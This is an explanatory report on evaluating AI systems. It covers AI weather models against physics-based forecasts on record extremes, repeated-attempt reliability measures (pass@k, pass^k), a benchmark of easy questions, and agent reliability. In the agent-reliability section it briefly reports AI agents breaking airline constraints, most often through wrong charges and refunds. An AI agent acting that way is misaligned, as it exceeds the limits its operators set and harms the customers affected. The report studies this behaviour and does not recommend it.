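| HRES | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES correctly forecast the most records of every kind. It also forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, and most of those forecasts were wrong. But it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so overforecasting can't explain its advantage there.

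The ranking of the models depended on how the researchers scored these errors. HRES generally came first, as in the original study, when they measured squared error only where a record had occurred. It came last at longer lead times when they used a weighted squared error that covers all cases but counts only errors involving values beyond the record. The weighted score also has a bias, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

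A warning service may well prefer HRES. For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 26 more than Aurora and raised 88 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra record caught. If a missed record does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, a service that acts on the forecasts without adjusting them is better off with HRES. For cold and wind, the break-even ratio is about 2. For deadly heat, many services would probably accept three or four false alarms to catch one more record.

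### Scoring a forecast that gives probabilities

Most weather services rely on an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome, rather than on a single forecast. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 30% probability of a new record. The ensemble is well calibrated if records occur about 30% of the time when it gives that probability.

The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be no higher than z, and let y be the temperature that occurs. Then

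CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. At each temperature z, the score takes the gap between the forecast probability and what happened, squares it, and adds up the results. Lower is better. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is simply the size of the error. To focus on records, researchers add up only the part above the record, but they still include every day.

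The next table shows these scores for the earlier example, where the temperature is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C and the record is 38 °C.

| Forecast | CRPS, record days only | CRPS, all days | CRPS above the record, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 35 °C | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Always 40 °C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% for 30 °C, 50% for 40 °C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The forecast with the correct probabilities scores best in both columns that cover all days, but on record days alone, the forecaster who always predicts 40 °C comes first.

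*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) measures how much information about extremes a single-valued forecast contains. A forecast of 36 °C may point to a record, for instance, if the same model's earlier forecasts of 36 °C were often followed by records. The study replaced each forecast with a set of probabilities based on what had happened after similar forecasts by the same model, then scored those probabilities against ERA5 for 2020 using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The AI model GraphCast beat the physics-based HRES on every kind of record and at every lead time tested.

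This score measured potential performance, because they fitted the probabilities to the same year that they scored. If they had used earlier years, the method would have given any new record a probability of zero, since it can only predict values in the data it was fitted to. When the October study applied the same kind of score to 2022, HRES did best at short lead times, but Aurora and GraphCast overtook it on cold records at longer ones. The study also found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less. Most of the difference in their scores came from calibration, which a forecasting centre can often improve.

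### AI ensembles against the physics-based ensemble

Newer AI models produce ensembles directly. The magazine Physics World reported that the team behind the original study was already testing these models. Two other groups published results in October.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble and WeatherGen 21% lower. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%, which still left it behind both AI models.

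Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, which removed the gap. The AI models' advantage over a corrected physics-based forecast is therefore smaller than the first comparison suggests, and it lies mostly in how accurate their probabilities are.

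Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid to test four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. The table gives the reduction in the CRPS above the record, compared with the physics-based ensemble. A negative number means the AI model did worse.

| Records | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four AI models | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold, all four AI models | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |
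| Wind, three AI models | 16% to 19% | smaller, but still positive |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | −29% | negative |

GenCast-mini is a small model, so its wind results may not apply to the full version. But two of the larger models, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast, also fell almost 5% behind in ten-day wind forecasts when the researchers counted only values far beyond the old record.

A model can score better across all days without forecasting the records themselves any better. Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from cases where no record occurred. On the heat records that did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how hot a record day will be. The other three models improved both when records occurred and when they didn't. For cold far beyond the record,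 WeatherNext 2 did much better on the records themselves, with an average score of 0.38 compared with 0.74.

### The disagreement over which records occurred

Researchers usually check global forecasts against an estimate of the weather on a grid, because weather stations don't cover the whole world. Two such estimates are ERA5 and ECMWF's own analysis, which provides the starting state for HRES and uses a newer model and a finer grid than ERA5. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 in 2022 and 795,818 in the analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

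As is common practice, the original study checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis. It also checked HRES and two AI models against the analysis alone, and HRES did better there too. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, checking all the models against ERA5 and, separately, against the analysis. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) two days ahead for the same set of records, which they selected using ERA5.

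| Records and data used to measure error | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, ECMWF analysis (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, ECMWF analysis (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For record heat, HRES moves from last to first in accuracy when only the data used to measure the errors change. The same reversal occurs for record cold. The heat result also reverses in cases where HRES and an AI model both forecast a record, so the original study's check on such cases is not conclusive. For wind, HRES has the smallest error with either dataset, so wind is the strongest part of the original finding.

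The AI ensembles' results also depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records at midnight Greenwich time, and the AI ensembles did better at noon. They also checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records, where lower is better, was 10% lower than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 19% lower three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% lower. The station comparison is probably the fairest, since the AI models did not train directly on the station readings, although both gridded estimates draw on them.

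### How far the finding holds

For heat, the claim that AI models fail on records now looks too broad. It applies to models that forecast a single middle value, but AI ensembles did better than the leading physics-based ensemble in most tests. The evidence for AI on cold is also good but comes mainly from one study. For wind, physics-based models still do better in several comparisons, particularly at forecasting the strength of records that did occur.

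It is still unclear how far AI models can extrapolate. Both ensemble studies cover a single year, and only 28 cases in the ERA5 data for 2022 far exceeded the previous heat record, too few for firm conclusions about the most extreme heat. A more direct test would be to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them.

Average error hid a weakness in the single-valued AI models. GraphCast's temperature forecasts had a smaller average error than those of HRES beyond the first day or so, but anyone who used them as yes-or-no warnings in 2022 would have missed 70% of the heat records. Testing only on records revealed that weakness but made the AI models look worse than they were, because it left out HRES's false alarms. A forecasting centre needs to see both missed records and false alarms for each kind of weather. It also can't yet replace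 physics-based models entirely, because even the AI ensembles in these tests started from data that a physics-based system had helped to produce.

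## Does a model that is right once stay right on every attempt?

Most tests ask a model each question once. In use, the same question may come up thousands of times, and an LLM's answer can change between attempts even when the wording stays the same. In the asthma case of Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care on only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter. A test with one attempt would have recorded only a success or a failure.

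Developers build in some of this variation. A model writes a reply piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability and drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model takes the most probable piece every time. Even then, answers can differ. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and their agents still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. One cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two pieces are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice.

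### One success or all of them

Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same question. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. If the model succeeds with probability p on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For a single attempt, both equal p. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

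Testers don't know p, so they run n attempts and count c successes. Putting c/n into the formulas in place of p gives biased results. With one attempt per question, for example, c/n is always 0 or 1, and so is its fourth power. Averaging the fourth powers over all questions would then give ordinary accuracy, however erratic the model was.

The standard estimators avoid this by counting groups of attempts. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Then, for n of at least k,

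pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The denominator is the number of groups of k attempts that a tester could pick from the n attempts. C(c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) is the number that contain only failures. The tester does this calculation for each question and averages the results.

In the asthma case, the model was right on four of its 25 attempts (16%). There are 12,650 possible groups of four attempts, of which 5,985 contain only failures and one contains only successes. That gives a pass@4 of 53% and a pass^4 of less than 0.01%.

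The next table applies the estimators to six attempts at one question.

| Successes in six attempts | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0% |

A model that fails half the time can therefore get a perfect score on pass@4, while one failure in six attempts lowers a pass^4 score by two thirds.

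### Two models with 90% accuracy

Suppose model X has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every question, while model Y always succeeds on 90% of questions and always fails on the other 10%.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Same question four times, at least one success (pass@4) | 99.99% | 90% |
| Same question four times, all successes (pass^4) | 65.6% | 90% |
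| Same question three times, majority answer correct | 97.2% | 90% |
| Four different questions, all successes | 65.6% | 65.6% |

These models are the two extremes. For any model with average accuracy a, pass^k lies between aᵏ and a, and pass@k lies between a and 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. A buyer can't tell from accuracy alone where a model falls in those ranges.

X is more useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer, such as a programmer who can rerun it until its code passes a good set of automatic tests. Taking the majority answer over several attempts also helps with X, but not with Y. It would not have helped with the seven spacecraft scenarios that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong on every attempt. Y suits an office that cannot check answers quickly but can find out in advance which questions Y fails and give those to a person. This would not work with X, because any of its answers might be wrong.

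The last row of the table matters for long tasks because the chance of answering every question correctly in a series of different questions, each drawn at random, depends only on average accuracy. A job with twenty different steps would succeed about 12% of the time with either model, so a high pass^k on single questions doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish a long job.

### An exam made of easy questions

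On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of whether models repeatedly succeed on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes the test's 544 prompts, which cover 20 basic skills such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. In one prompt, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

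The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The main score, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the researchers ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. If they estimate pass^4 for each prompt as above and multiply the four results, a model that gets one of a family's 24 answers wrong loses two thirds of the credit for that family.

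OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and scoring 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. When one success in four attempts was enough, the top five models all scored 100%.

The looser score, which measures only whether a model can do these tasks, hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, it ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

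If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. In this respect Astra is closer to model Y than to model X, though it isn't a pure case of Y, because it got at least one answer right in every family.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a single-attempt score of 96% to 98% can still fail most multi-step tasks. If errors are independent, a model fails more than half the time only on tasks with at least 17 steps at 96%, or 35 steps at 98%.

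### Text, images and extra reasoning

The exam has 316 prompts with images and 228 with text only. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%.

Image prompts make up 58% of the total, which explains some of that 73%. After adjusting for this, the models were still at least 1.9 times as likely to get an image prompt wrong as a text prompt. The overall score may therefore understate how reliably a model would sort a company's written complaints, and it probably overstates how reliably one would count stock in photographs.

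Many current models can spend more time reasoning before they answer, but Kelly and colleagues found that this helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because more reasoning can catch a mistake in a calculation, since the numbers are still there to check, but a model that has misread a picture may keep reasoning from the wrong description. More reasoning is therefore a poor fix for a model that miscounts boxes.

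### A test built from failures

The exam's easy questions were selected partly because models got them wrong, so they aren't a random sample. The researchers started from mistakes widely shared on social media, then wrote new questions of similar kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

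The filter admits many questions that models usually answer correctly. With five models and four attempts each, a question has 20 chances to produce an error. If each attempt has a 5% chance of failing, the question is admitted 64% of the time. But questions that no model ever misses are never admitted, and those may be most of what people ask. So Astra's 92.4% doesn't mean that it is unreliable on one everyday question in thirteen.

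Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. A tester who samples questions in proportion to their use, as Musa proposed, may find fewer new faults but gets better evidence of how often a user will encounter one. Humanity's First Exam is mostly a fault-finding test, so it provides good evidence that even the best models make inconsistent errors on simple material, but weak evidence of how often a particular customer will see them.

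Another reason for caution is that Google wrote the exam and also develops several of the models it tested. Outsiders can inspect only 112 of the prompts. Google keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train on the answers, but outsiders therefore can't check those answers or confirm that Google's own teams have kept away from them. The results don't suggest favouritism, since OpenAI's models took the top two places on single attempts. The filter may even have put Google at a disadvantage. Of the five models that supplied the failures, two were Gemini models, two were Claude models and only one came from OpenAI, so the exam may over-represent weaknesses common to the Gemini and Claude families.

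Small differences in the ranking also deserve little weight. A model tends to pass or fail all four prompts in a family together, so the effective sample size is closer to 136 than to 544. A score of 92.4% on 136 families has a margin of error of about four or five points, which is small enough to distinguish Astra from Gemini 4 Carbon but too large to distinguish it from a model two points behind.

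The comparison with people is less clear than the exam's name implies. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, which would raise that figure, but single attempts can't show how consistent people are. Giving some raters 16 attempts at each question would help measure this.

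Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Some improvement by newer models is to be expected, since the questions date from May and June and models of that time got them wrong. Google is now offering prizes to members of the public who find easy questions that current models still get wrong. This should keep the exam difficult, but it will make scores from different editions hard to compare.

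### Four kinds of reliability in agents

An agent can be unreliable in ways that a count of correct answers doesn't show. Rabanser and colleagues divide agent reliability into four dimensions, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Five attempts at each task |
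| Robustness | Technical faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's own confidence rating after each task |
| Safety | Compliance with constraints, severity of harm | Another model's review of what the agent did |

The outcome consistency metric scores each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed, so repeated failure counts as consistent. Four successes in five attempts score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them.

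Technical faults hurt performance less than expected. The researchers made a fifth of tool calls or similar operations fail, and most agents recovered, for instance by trying again. Rewording the instructions distinguished the models better. The researchers used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, and some models lost noticeably more accuracy than others, even though changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan" doesn't change the task. The newest models generally did somewhat better.

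These robustness scores could understate the problem because they compare average accuracy before and after a change. An agent that gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and then a different set of 80 right after rewording, receives a perfect score even though as many as 40 outcomes could have changed. Counting the tasks whose outcomes change would reveal this.

Predictability covers calibration and discrimination. Calibration means the same for an agent's stated confidence as for a weather ensemble's probabilities. An agent discriminates well if its confidence is usually higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that states 80% for everything and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so a user can't use its ratings to choose which results to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on the airline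 tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

On safety, the newest models broke the airline's constraints less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. Severe violations were rare, at least according to the model used as a judge.

Faults in a test can also look like faults in the agent. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original benchmark, 24 had errors such as wrong answers in the key. On Princeton's online dashboard for the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an accuracy of 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the 26 tasks without errors. Its predictability score is also higher on those 26 tasks, at 0.78 compared with 0.56, presumably because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

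### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it hasn't. The table uses data from the dashboard to compare two generations of Google's smaller Flash model on the sound airline tasks only.

| | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
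| General tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On the general tasks, accuracy rose by 33 points and reliability by 10 points on the same scale. But reliability started higher, so it is fairer to compare how much each score's gap to a perfect score shrank. The accuracy gap shrank by 61% and the reliability gap by 38%. On the airline tasks, the reductions were nearly equal, at 53% and 50%.

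Reliability lagged more in the larger Pro models. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, failures on the general tasks fell by half, while the reliability gap shrank by only 18%. On the airline tasks, failures fell by 37% and the gap by 26%. These four comparisons come from one company, and rounding affects the smaller ones, but they support the limited conclusion that consistency has barely improved, rather than that reliability in general has plateaued. For Flash, consistency rose by 0.05 on the general tasks and 0.03 on the airline tasks.

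The gain in predictability is also less impressive than it looks, because the predictability score (1 minus the Brier score) tends to rise with accuracy even if an agent learns nothing about when it will fail. An agent that always gave its average accuracy, a, as its confidence would score 1 − a(1 − a). For Gemini 3.5 Flash that is about 0.84 on both sets of tasks, higher than the 0.80 and 0.82 it received for its actual ratings. The older model's ratings scored 0.64 and 0.60, further below the 0.75 and 0.76 or so that a fixed rating would have earned. Nobody knows an agent's accuracy on new work exactly, so a fixed rating would do a little worse in practice. Still, a firm that planned to let Gemini 3.5 Flash approve its own work whenever it reported high confidence should first check that its failures get lower ratings than its successes.

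Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would need no separate measure of reliability. This holds only when a model is almost perfectly accurate, because lower accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent outcomes. Outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is accuracy, so a model with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96. At 80% accuracy, roughly what Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved on both sets of tasks, the minimum is only 0.36.

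### The same model in different hands

Differences between users can matter even more than differences between attempts. Zhao argues that a reliability claim should name the users and the conditions of use, and that a separate mix of uses for each user is not enough to support such a claim.

An average over users can mislead, as models X and Y show. Every user of X gets 90% reliability in the long run. Y always answers the same nine tenths of questions correctly and always fails on the rest, so its reliability depends on what each user asks. If each of 1,000 customers has a single recurring question, Y works every time for 900 of them and never works for the other 100. Averaged over all customers, 90% of requests succeed with either model.

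A model's reliability can also differ between users because they word their requests differently. Suppose a model handles a refund request correctly 98% of the time in formal English and 80% of the time in the phrasing that a tenth of customers use. The overall rate is 96.2%, but those customers encounter failures ten times as often as the rest. Rabanser and colleagues average over their paraphrases, which is reasonable for comparing models, but a company that wants to know whether some customers get worse service needs to report results for each kind of phrasing separately.

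According to Zhao, benchmark results can still contribute to a claim about a particular group of users, as long as the benchmark's scope and sampling match the intended use or someone gives a justified argument connecting the benchmark to that use.

### The required success rate changes the headline

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It fits a curve that relates task length to the agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance.

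In November 2025, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The first figure is almost eleven times the second, even though both describe the same model on the same tasks. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Because both estimates date from late 2025, they don't show how long a task current models can handle.

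If the fitted curve keeps its shape, the 90% horizon would be only about 7 minutes. This is an extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, a headline figure of nearly five hours is of little use to a manager who can accept one failure in ten.

Even the 80% horizon doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task. An agent could reach 80% by succeeding four times in five on every task of that length, like model X, or by always succeeding on four fifths of the tasks and always failing the rest, like model Y. A user who plans to run one job every night needs to know which pattern the agent is closer to, and the quickest way to find out is to run that job many times.

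### Tasks with several valid answers

To calculate pass^k, a tester must mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Humanity's First Exam makes this easy by asking questions with definite answers and leaving out tasks such as generating pictures. But many requests have more than one good answer, so a model's responses to them can differ between attempts without being wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent's actions don't always need to be consistent, so they let users leave the action metrics out of the consistency score for open-ended work. A bank that has to audit refunds may want its agent to take the same steps in the same order every time, but someone who asks for advertising slogans on five different days would be badly served by the same slogans each time.

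A tester can still use pass^k on open-ended tasks by setting conditions that every acceptable answer must meet. For example, a letter confirming a refund might have to give the right amount and date and promise nothing the company hasn't authorised, however it is worded. Four different letters would count as four successes if they all met these conditions. The result is only as good as the conditions, and two firms could reasonably choose different ones.

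Judgement calls are harder, because people may want consistency even when they disagree about the answer. The public is split 60–40 over whether to serve a pizza customer just outside the delivery limit. A model that matched this split by deciding at random on each request would treat two customers at the same address alike only about 52% of the time.

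## Why is a model strong on one task and weak on a similar one?

Jagged performance means that a model does well on some tasks and poorly on others that look similar. Model Y, the invented model that always fails on the same tenth of questions, would be easy to manage if those questions had something obvious in common, but the failures of real models often don't. Jagged performance can therefore surprise even users who have tested a model on what they thought was the same kind of work.

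### An experiment with consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues in September 2023, provides the best-known evidence. The researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and measured how well each one worked without help. They then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

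Some of the work involved ideas, analysis and persuasive writing for a new product launch. The other assignment was a brand strategy case that the researchers selected to be beyond GPT-4's ability. To solve it, a consultant had to reconcile spreadsheet figures with subtle clues in interview notes.

According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks on a product task than those without it, worked about 25% faster, and received ratings about 32% higher from graders. The weaker half of the consultants gained most. On a brand case, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who were also given an introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the point in the interviews, and the consultants tended to follow its answer.

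The study used one case, picked because the model would fail on it, so it can't show how common such tasks are. It also measured people working with a model, not the model alone. The introduction to prompts may have raised the consultants' trust in GPT-4 more than their ability to check it, though that is a guess. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result doesn't show how a current model would do on the same case.

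### How the boundary has moved

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared generations of models on six benchmarks and found that later generations could solve a larger share of the tasks on each one. The gains were greater on harder tasks in four of the six benchmarks, and this pattern was statistically clear in three of those four, which cover hacking challenges, advanced mathematics and command-line work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) sensibly concludes that a finding that agents can't do something needs retesting on each new model.

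A new version of a model doesn't improve on every task. *AutoLab* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models on 36 research and engineering tasks. Three of the newer models did modestly better overall, and the fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, did worse. It still scored 0.88 on developing machine-learning models, but scored at or near zero on puzzles, system optimisation and programming graphics processors. MiMo v2.5 Pro improved on model development but got worse at programming graphics processors. With so few tasks in each category, some of these changes could be noise.

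The gap is widest in vision. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), six models and three people attempted 85 visual items, five for each of 17 tasks such as counting faces or regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered nine correctly (10.6%). Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding leaderboards, answered three correctly. The people averaged 96.1%. The models mostly solved different items, and no item was solved by all six, but a few lucky guesses could produce the same pattern.

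### Length, training data and missing information

A model sometimes does worse on one of two tasks that look alike to a person because that task takes many more steps, and each extra step is another chance to fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) introduced tasks with adjustable difficulty that are easy but tedious for people. The models of that time all failed once the difficulty was set high enough.

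A model may also do badly on a pattern because it was rare in the training data. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) asked agents to reproduce published research, and every agent did worse on more recent papers. The researchers speculate that the training data contains less about recent papers, but also that these papers use more computing power and are harder to scale down. Each agent had only an hour on one graphics processor, so the second explanation alone could account for the result. Comparing old and new papers that need the same amount of computing would help separate the two explanations.

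Another proposed cause is that developers concentrate training on tasks whose answers they can check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Scoring is easy when a program can verify a proof or run code, but much harder for a judgement such as whether an interview undermines a sales forecast. The replication study offers indirect support. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent called Faraday, with a judge scoring the work. Before that training, Faraday was the weakest of all the agents, and its performance declined fastest on recent papers.

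This suggests that rewarding a kind of task improves performance on it, but not that models fail at other kinds because training neglected them. Programming, for example, is both easy to check and common in the training data, so either could explain why models do well at it. A better experiment would give two copies of a model the same amount of further training, one on only checkable tasks and the other on a mixture, then compare them on tasks that require judgement.

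The request may lack information required for a good answer. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health study, for example, models given the original prompt for the asthma patient reliably recommended emergency care only when the prompt included test results. Irrelevant details can also do harm, as when normal blood test results stopped ChatGPT Health from showing its crisis line. Missing information is still the easiest cause for users to check, because they can add it and ask again.

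None of this explains the brand case very well, because the clue was in the interview notes and the difficulty was recognizing that it mattered. Errors on exceptions to rules often involve the same difficulty.

### A game with two layers

Many tasks depend on intermediate quantities, such as the subtotals on an invoice. A model might learn these well enough for most cases but not all. Tsiokos (2026) tested this idea in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* with a game simple enough to check exhaustively.

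In each round, a small neural network sees a board with four records. Each record puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot, and the upper layer is to forecast what kind of board will come next.

Only the total in slot 1 matters for the forecast. The board is low if the total is 1 or less, high if it is 2 or more, and neutral if it is in between. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2, neutral with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/4. When it is on, the probabilities for low and high swap. The right forecast after a neutral board therefore depends on earlier boards.

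Tsiokos trained networks on the forecast alone and never gave them the totals. He used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal state. Before training, a probe could read the slot 1 total on 26–37% of boards, and afterwards on 97–98%. For the other four slots, which the forecast doesn't need, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe could still read the totals for those slots about 38% of the time, so the information was harder to read but still present.

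The network's forecasts were almost perfect on average for ordinary sequences, but on sequences designed to test its memory, the worst forecasts misplaced about 0.25 of the probability. The correct forecasts for the two switch positions differ by that same amount, so the error was as large as if the network had the switch in the wrong position.

In later runs, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible sets of totals. Three networks got the category wrong for 58, 328 and 87 of them. Of these 473 errors, 433 had a slot 1 total at or next to one of the two cut-offs, though only 3.8% of the boards have such a total.

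He then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the number of misread boards in each of three runs.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the totals a network has learned to calculate into its forecast | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Supply exact totals through a separate input for each value, instead of as fractions | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Train on the exact probabilities instead of sampled outcomes | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |

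The networks in the first row had learned to calculate the totals mostly correctly, but they used them poorly in their forecasts until Tsiokos connected the two. Teaching networks to calculate the totals didn't help by itself. In one comparison, networks trained on both the totals and the forecast misread 473 to 815 boards, more than networks trained on the forecast alone.

A network could also lose a skill. Tsiokos started with one that calculated every total correctly and trained it further only on the forecast. After a single update with the standard training method, it got 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences right in the three runs. Gaps in the training data can't fully explain results like these, because the networks being compared were trained on the same data.

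The experiment can't show that an LLM's errors have the same source. These networks have about 40,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and a different design from LLMs. Each condition had only three runs, which is few given how much the results vary, and some networks failed the test even with exact totals. LLMs also train on far more varied material. When Tsiokos changed the game so that any of the five totals might matter, probes could read all of them on 88–95% of boards, which suggests that varied training might fill some of the gaps. He proposes looking for the same pattern in larger systems by checking whether a known intermediate quantity is readable, whether the answer uses it and whether it remains after further training.

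### The "cognitive dark matter" hypothesis

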